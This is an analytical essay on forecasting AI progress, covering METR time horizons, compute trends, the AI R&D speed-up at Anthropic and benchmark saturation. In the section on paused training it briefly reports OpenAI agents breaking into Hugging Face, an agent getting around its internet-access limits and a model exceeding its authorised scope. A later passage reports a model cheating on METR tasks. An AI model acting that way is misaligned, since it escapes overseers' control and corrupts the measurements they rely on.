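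Given this slope, compute alone does not explain how fast horizons have grown. If algorithms account for the rest, they improve about 3.5-fold a year, but this figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval that works out to between 2-fold and 37-fold. If training compute stood still for a year while algorithms kept improving at about 3.5-fold, the horizon would still grow by a factor of 1.8.

The forecasts use OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, in which compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. If the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer, and even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

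None of this delay falls within the next twelve months. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that a change in compute takes effect immediately, but companies need time to turn new chips into finished models, so a slowdown in chip purchases would show up later in time horizons. Their dates already look too late, because something other than the steady growth of compute has been speeding up the trend. If models reached about 40 hours on TH2 in November 2026 and the reported doubling time of 3.6 months holds, they will reach a working month of 167 hours around the middle of 2027.

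### The break of 2024

A new method, such as the step-by-step reasoning that arrived with o1-preview in September 2024, may change the pace within a year. Companies train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index from a coding test called WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each series and used them to predict the later part, then added one more AI model to the data and repeated this. On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

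WeirdML showed no acceleration, but the series is too short to rule one out. The test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting companies have not focused on in training. The other three measures mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Reasoning models arrived together with heavier reinforcement learning and more computation when answering, so Epoch AI cannot tell which of these caused the gain.

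In a separate analysis of the ECI alone, with data up to December 2025, Epoch dated the break to April 2024. The frontier rose about 15 points a year afterwards, nearly twice as fast as before. Reasoning models could still have caused the break, even though April is five months before o1-preview, because the date of a break is imprecise and a jump in the score makes it appear earlier. If the score jumps and then rises more steeply, two connected lines can fit it only if the steeper one begins before the jump. At these rates, a jump of three points in September would be enough to move the apparent break to April.

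A forecaster who used the old rate in spring 2024 would have projected a value about 7 points too low for a year later. As a rule of thumb, five points equal one doubling of the 80% horizon, so the projected horizon would have been too short by a factor of 2.6.

Refitting the line afterwards helps surprisingly little. If a company releases models at even intervals and the growth rate changes once, the fitted rate moves from the old rate towards the new one by the fraction

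f² × (3 − 2f)

where f is the share of the fitted period that lies after the change. With six years of data, one of them after the change, f is one sixth and the fitted rate has covered only 7% of the distance. If the true doubling time had dropped from seven months to four, the line would show 6.6 months. A projection for the following year would be 3.5-fold growth instead of 8-fold. With a three-year window, the fitted rate would have covered 26% of the distance by then, which is still not much.

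The gains from a new method can also run out. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of training compute is a 50-fold increase that can't be repeated. *METR Time Horizons* uses this reasoning to predict that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, and something similar happened to training runs after 2017. The argument is sound unless another source of growth takes over before this one runs out, and by late 2026 there was a candidate.

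### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI systems now do much of the work of developing new AI systems. If this speeds up research, better models will lead to faster progress, which will lead to better models, and a trend fitted to earlier years will underestimate the pace.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of whether this is happening. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, staffing and AI use.

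The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

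The estimate has also risen quickly. The document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, as Zvi notes, and the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR got 1.9 because it added newer models that Anthropic had not released. A few extra models can change the estimate this much, which is a weakness of any slope fitted to a single year.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. If AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, as METR guesses, Anthropic would have progressed at only about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

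Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of what it removed: how much progress came from compute, data and algorithms, the forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the cuts. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says it is hard to tell by how much.

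Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its internal ones. Its public risk report of August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated from figures in the report's private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The two statements are compatible, since 1.97 is below two, but a forecaster would have drawn different conclusions from them.

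### How much of the speed-up is AI?

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain doesn't necessarily mean an equal gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, vague questions and reliance on people's estimates of such effects, which are often wrong.

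Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put that figure into several standard economic models. In each, he found that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. The result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and he says that others at METR disagree with him.

AI systems working alone have achieved far less. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, at a cost METR roughly estimates at $2,500 for each further 1%. The two best AI systems, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved speed-ups of 1% and 1.5%, and the apparent gains of two older ones were noise. This is consistent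 with the findings at Anthropic, where staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant, and suggests that in mid-2026 the speed-up from AI still depended on the people using it.

A more ordinary explanation is also possible: Anthropic spent more. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI. METR's finding on training compute addresses only part of the spending explanation, because a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and data. The two explanations also overlap, because when Anthropic pays to run thousands of AI agents on its research, the result is an effect of both spending and AI.

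Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while by adopting what others have already shown to work. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with this, as is Epoch's estimate that the public frontier rises about 14 points a year, with no clear speed-up since late 2024.

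Whitfill and colleagues' model gives another reason for doubt. One version includes research labour, with values estimated for OpenAI. If the staff's answer were true of the whole company, and AI had multiplied its research labour by 12, horizons would eventually be about twice as long as otherwise, a one-time gain. To keep progress at nearly twice its old rate, effective labour would have to grow more than tenfold every year. Either METR's estimate is too high, or other changes contributed more than METR thinks, or the model gives too little weight to labour. The third is quite possible, since labour does not limit progress at all in the model's main version.

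AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research by late 2026, but it's much less certain that it had doubled the pace of the frontier. The difference matters a great deal for a forecast. The next table multiplies the public frontier's 14 ECI points a year by METR's various figures and converts the results into horizons with the five-point rule.

| Speed-up applied to the frontier | Doublings in a year | Year-ahead factor |
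|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 7 |
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's alternative analyses) | 3.1 | 8 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 3.9 | 15 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's models) | 5.3 | 40 |
| 2.8 (top of the 95% interval) | 7.8 | 230 |

The last row is hard to take seriously as a forecast, partly because the five-point rule comes from models with much shorter horizons. But even going from no speed-up to a speed-up of 1.4 doubles the projection. A forecaster who finds the two cases equally plausible should expect roughly tenfold growth, with a wide range around it.

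### OpenAI's perplexity data

In November 2026 OpenAI released a different kind of evidence. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which are models that have been through pretraining only. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Log-perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

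log-perplexity = −(average of log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, which are usual, a value of 0.76 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 47%.

Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics when the company moved to a base model at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 50%. Zvi reads the chart as showing that OpenAI's pretraining improved very little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and again with the next internal model.

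If the chart is right, forecasters have a leading indicator, because a company can measure a base model months before it releases the finished product. But several things about the data are in dispute:

- Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. Zvi doubts that this explains the curve but does not rule it out.
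- OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. The problem is worse between companies. Microsoft could report a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test text.
- The mathematics may have improved at the same time as the perplexity without improving because of it, since nearly everything about these models gets better with time.

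The most serious objection is that the measure leaves out post-training. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, METR's horizon rose about a hundredfold, from 3.5 minutes to about six hours, while pretraining hardly improved. Anyone forecasting horizons from perplexity would have expected almost no progress. The data are more useful as a sign that the source of progress has changed again. Pretraining is now contributing after years in which post-training produced nearly all the gains, which makes faster growth in 2027 more plausible. Nobody has a reliable way to convert the pretraining improvement into hours of METR's horizon.

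### Forecasts for 2027

The boldest forecasts extrapolate the automation of research itself. Benjamin Todd did this with Anthropic's figures on the share of its AI research that Claude leads. In his projection, which Zvi passes on, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. Zvi adds that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study and has little confidence in this conclusion.

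*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, forecast that by the end of 2027 AI systems could do software tasks that take people more than a year. To get there from about 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would have to double roughly every 2.4 months, even at 50% success. The project's revised forecast, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), puts the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. If that stayed constant, the horizon would reach 320 to 415 hours, or eight to ten working weeks, by the end of 2027, though the project expects the doubling time to shrink.

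Reaching eight to ten working weeks requires only that the present trend continue, while reaching a working year requires it to speed up by about two thirds, starting immediately. METR's findings at Anthropic make such a speed-up conceivable, but using it as the central forecast assumes that one company's disputed acceleration applies to the entire frontier.

### When a company stops

Every projection so far assumes that companies keep training and releasing models. OpenAI repeatedly paused or delayed training in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for upcoming products for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access.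 OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. By 17 November, Willison (2026) was discussing a new successor, Astra 6.2, and noted that it scored slightly below Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks.

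Pauses of this length add little error to a one-year forecast. If the horizon doubles every four months, losing two weeks of progress makes it 8% shorter than it would have been, and losing a month makes it 16% shorter. The forecast would be off by a factor of two only if progress halted for a full doubling time, which is seven months at the old pace and less than four at the pace reported for TH2. A halt at one company matters less when another company is about to set the record.

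When a company delays a release rather than pausing training, its research can continue. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that were still unreleased when METR reported on them. Zvi points out that one can argue from the public record that Anthropic's pace had not changed apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. A forecast of the public frontier could therefore be too high and a forecast of the internal frontier too low in the same year. When the company releases its next model, the public frontier makes up the lost progress in one step.

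An agreed slowdown across the industry would change the pace more than any of these. Amodei called for one in September 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it, according to The Indian Express. Public support may not change any company's schedule, though. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing, which Zvi quotes, that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

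## When the test runs out, and what scores say about real work

Even if companies keep releasing models at the expected pace, nobody can score a forecast when the models are too capable for the test to measure by the target date. This happened to several well-known tests in 2026.

### Percentages have a ceiling

A percentage cannot grow exponentially for long. A score of 5% can double four times, to 80%, but a fifth doubling would take it past 100%. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% and then the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

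In the meantime, in June 2026, Epoch AI had published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of all its problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Errors can limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. In MMLU, the multiple-choice test from the 2021 forecasting contest, about 6.5% of the questions contain mistakes, so that limit is not much above 93%. Lee points out that frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and that the differences between them could be noise.

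Near the ceiling, a single problem can decide whether a forecast passes. On a 43-problem test, a model that fails one problem has odds of success of 42 to 1, and a model that fails two has odds of about 20 to 1. The second failure roughly halves the odds, which is the entire margin the factor-of-two standard allows.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, rose even faster. People can solve all of the puzzles. The best model scored 0.5% at the release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. Between March and July the score doubled about every three weeks, and six more weeks at that pace would have taken it to roughly 120%. Assuming instead that the odds (the score divided by its distance from 100%) kept growing at the same rate gives about two thirds, close to the actual result. Two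 data points are too few to recommend this method, but it cannot project a score above 100%.

The result also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports a second score from the same day, 99.9%, with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the comparable figure. In odds, the two scores differ by a factor of about 600. Marcus suspects that much of AI's recent progress comes from additions such as harnesses and code interpreters, not from larger models. A forecast should therefore name the harness as well as the test.

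Percentages and odds give different impressions of the same progress, and neither is obviously the right scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no right scale. To say that it is growing exponentially, or that one model was a big leap, we would need units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data supports his argument, which is strong against claims about capability in general. But a forecast of a score on a particular test requires only that the test stay the same and leave room for higher scores.

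### Why nothing bounds the horizon from above

METR's time horizon isn't capped at 100% like a test score, because there is always a longer task. But METR can only measure horizons that its tasks are long enough to test, and the longest tasks in TH1.1 take people about 30 hours. When a model starts to solve the hardest tasks, the confidence interval for its time horizon becomes very wide.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and these results are the only evidence of its horizon. If the steepness in METR's success formula is 1, the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the task length. The best estimate of the horizon is therefore 16 hours times the ratio of passes to failures.

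| Tasks passed out of ten | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 hours |
| 7 | 37 hours |
| 8 | 64 hours |
| 9 | 144 hours |
| 10 | no upper limit |

Each extra pass raises the estimate by more than the last one did. After ten passes, a horizon of 10,000 hours fits the results slightly better than one of 1,000 hours, and there is no evidence against a still higher value. Short horizons remain implausible, because a model with a 16-hour horizon would pass all ten tasks only about once in a thousand tries. The results therefore support only a lower bound on the horizon.

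METR's suite contains tasks of many lengths, but the same thing happens once a model fails few of the long ones. Some rounds of METR's bootstrap leave out most of the tasks the model failed, and the horizon comes out extremely high. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so lopsided. The estimate of 12 hours is 2.4 times the lower end of 5 hours, while the upper end of 66 hours is 5.5 times the estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

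Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went past the limit of METR's test suite. METR added it to the chart on 8 May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. By August, METR had added no more models to that page. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the models without a value, but the test's limit may not be the reason, because METR also skips models when it lacks staff time.

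In June, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these estimates robust. The highest is about 25 times the lowest, or a year and a half of growth at a four-month doubling time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success had raised the horizon by only 42%. How cheating is counted matters much more for a stronger model because the estimate now depends on a few long tasks. In the example above, changing one of ten passes to a failure cuts the horizon from unlimited to 144 hours.

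### Room for a year of growth

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a horizon of 214 minutes on the TH1.1 tasks. Projecting from there to August 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives about 12 hours and a four-month doubling time gives about 28 hours. Mythos Preview showed that the slower forecast was too low. But TH1.1 could not have shown that the faster one was too high, or distinguished it from a forecast of 60 hours. A saturated suite can rule out only forecasts that are too low, so scoring forecasts on it tends to favour the fast ones.

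To score a year-ahead forecast, a suite must have enough room above the current frontier to measure a year of expected growth. TH1.1 never had enough. When METR introduced the suite in January 2026, the frontier time horizon was about six hours and could grow only by a factor of 2.7 before measurements became unreliable. At a four-month doubling time, that growth takes less than six months.

Marcus thinks the alarm about a broken chart is misplaced because models have exhausted the suite only at 50% success, leaving plenty of room to measure progress at 80% and even more at 95%. He is right that the 80% horizon is still measurable. Naam puts it at about four hours for Mythos Preview. But going from four hours to 16 takes only two doublings, or about eight months at the recent pace, so switching to the 80% horizon does not provide a full year of measurable progress.

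Horizons at higher success thresholds are harder to measure. METR explains that measuring one at 99% would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks would distort the result. If one task in twenty is faulty, even a perfect model may not reach 95%. Marcus's main complaint, that 50% success is far from reliable work, still stands, but it concerns how people use the number, and a forecast can be accurate even if they misuse it.

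Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. METR uses only the times of people who succeed, which raises the cost further. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would sign up for a task lasting several weeks, since they might have to leave their jobs.

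### The new suite

METR extended its range on 20 November 2026 with the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in TH2. Faisal, citing a report by the news site The Information, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months on this suite, or about 110 days. That is between the two recent doubling times METR had found on TH1.1, which were 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. It is also within METR's interval for the since-2023 figure. TH2 therefore gives no sign that growth has slowed, and no clear sign that it has sped up beyond what METR had already measured.

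A rough check across the two suites gives a similar answer. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February and Astra had one of 40 hours in September, the horizon doubled every four months. But over so short a period, an error in either horizon can change the result a lot. Most of the human times in TH2 are estimates. If the estimates for week-long tasks are double the true times, Astra's real horizon is 20 hours and the doubling time becomes nine and a half months. Estimated times have already distorted the doubling time measured on SWE-bench Verified.

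At the reported pace, the horizon would grow from about 40 hours to about 400 in a year. Checking that result in November 2027 will require tasks that take a person at least ten working weeks. At METR's minimum rate, paying one person to attempt such a task once costs $20,000.

### The same kind of models at work

Even if METR or someone else does build such tasks and the projection turns out to be right, it will still be a projection about tests. Some direct evidence of how far it carries over to ordinary work has come from inside AI companies since September 2026.

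OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, first published in September and updated on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents succeed without human intervention at research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them. It groups the tasks by how long OpenAI thinks they would take a person. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

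The rise from 13% to 35% multiplies the odds of success by 3.6, although these figures look modest beside a horizon of 40 hours. METR's success formula can convert the rates into approximate time horizons. The calculation below treats the tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, and draws the success curve through the two resulting points.

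| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, the horizon on real tasks is far shorter than on METR's tasks, but it has grown at a similar pace. The 80% horizon has barely changed, because the agents improved more on the longer tasks, which made the success curve shallower. The 80% figures are less certain, since they are extrapolated to tasks of about 15 minutes from data on tasks of two hours or more.

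Success also varies widely with the kind of work, and a single time horizon for "research" hides most of this variation. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs, but in only 35% when they launched them and 25% when they wrote code for the systems that run finished models. They succeeded 72% of the time at answering technical questions, but only 29% of the time at building training and test environments, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The odds of success differ by a factor of 11 between the best and worst of these tasks. If the tasks were equally long, that would be more than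 a year of progress at a four-month doubling time.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam bases his criticism of METR's chart on such company data. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Google published similar data for a single period when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model. Using the ECI scores of the companies' models, he estimates that METR's chart would show horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario is too high by more than a factor of 100.

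His chart-based estimates are plausible. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is just under nine hours, and a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should have an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours if the usual ratio holds. He also adjusted OpenAI's reported success rates in the agents' favor, raising them to allow for researchers who set ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. The gap is therefore real and still needs to be explained.

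Much of the gap probably comes from the human times. METR's testers are new to each project, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten, and points out that the gap is well above that, at 33. Dividing 33 by ten, though, leaves a factor of only 3.3, which is six or seven months of growth at the recent pace. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took up to 18 times as long as maintainers, and dividing by 18 leaves a factor of less than two. But that comparison covered only a few tasks, and OpenAI's times are estimates, so nobody knows how much of the gap would remain if METR and OpenAI measured human times the same way.

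Scoring explains another part of the difference. A program scores METR's tasks, while OpenAI's researchers need results they can use. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. METR found in follow-up work that success drops substantially when someone judges the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

The definition of a task may matter too. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split up that work. If some of OpenAI's eight-hour jobs are bundles of shorter ones, agents will fail at them more often than at a METR task of the same length. An agent that succeeds at 90% of one-hour jobs will complete eight independent ones in a row only 43% of the time.

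These explanations make the gap less damaging to METR's measurements, but they confirm Naam's point about how people use those measurements. Anyone who reads a 40-hour horizon as a week of an employee's work will be wrong by a large factor. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the benchmark gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. For example, a program can score every METR task, none involves working or competing with other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. He also objects that the human times come from a small, biased group.

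OpenAI's agents face all of these complications, yet their odds of success about tripled in seven months. The frontier horizon on METR's tasks rose roughly as much over the same period. The chart seems to have been a fair guide to the direction of performance at OpenAI, though a poor guide to its level.

### Is the gap growing?

A constant gap would not hurt a growth forecast. If real work lags METR's chart by a factor of 33 and both grow at the same rate, the lag is about five doublings. At the pace reported for TH2, that is 18 months, so the forecaster only has to move every date 18 months later. METR expects something like this across different kinds of work, and in follow-up research it found similar exponential trends in other domains, with horizons at very different levels.

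Naam argues that the gap is widening because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon has grown too slowly to keep up. The conversion in the table above supports his argument at 80% success. A forecast that started from the internal 80% horizon and assumed a doubling time of 3.6 months would be too high by a factor of about 6.5 after a year if growth continued at its rate since March. At 50% success, the same mistake would make the forecast too high by a factor of 1.9, which just meets the factor-of-two standard. Most of the disagreement between Naam and those who extrapolate the chart therefore depends on how reliable an agent has to be before its work counts.

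Seven months of data from one company cannot settle the question, partly because the tasks keep changing. As models improve, researchers may give them harder work of the same nominal length, in which case the success rate would understate progress. Researchers may also learn which jobs agents do well and delegate more of those, which would inflate the rate. OpenAI warns of the second possibility, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The company also changed its method between the September and November reports, so its series has a problem much like METR's with its suites. OpenAI could remove most of this uncertainty by giving each new model the same sample of old research tasks.

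Unaided success is also a narrow measure of usefulness. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours*, OpenAI reported in September that agents still needed human intervention on more than half of their four-to-eight-hour jobs. Yet its researchers were using them more and more. The median researcher's agents cost over $600 a day at list prices by mid-August and $2,400 by October. In an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer using a 2024 model.

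The poll had only 28 respondents, and people may overrate a tool they don't pay for themselves. Still, the answers suggest that an agent with a 16-minute horizon can be worth more than 16 minutes of work. A researcher can run several agents at once and keep only the successful results. This works well when results are quick to check, but badly when checking takes almost as long as doing the job.

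### Work without a checkable answer

Besides the longer tasks, METR gave models others that depend on judgement. Newsroom America, retelling an article from MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, which is METR's own speciality, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised by the results.

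Progress may be slower on work that is hard to verify, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI therefore cautions that the acceleration it found may not extend to such work. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic has the same limit. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the estimate holds at least for tasks that are easy to measure. METR also found similar trends across domains, but this is only partly reassuring because those tasks, too, were ones that someone could score.

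A trend line can't be projected from a result like the one for test design. If no design is useful, the score is zero, which has no growth rate and is compatible with any date for the first useful design. A score near zero doesn't mean progress will be slow, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months. But test design may not improve as quickly, because METR's staff have to read each proposed test and decide whether they would use it, while a computer can check an ARC-AGI-3 solution immediately.

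OpenAI's account of where its research ideas come from gives a first hint that models are beginning to contribute to them. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers credited people with all the central ideas and the models with helping to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them told the company that the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change, Infobae reports. The post-training and safety monitoring researchers still credited people with every idea they named.
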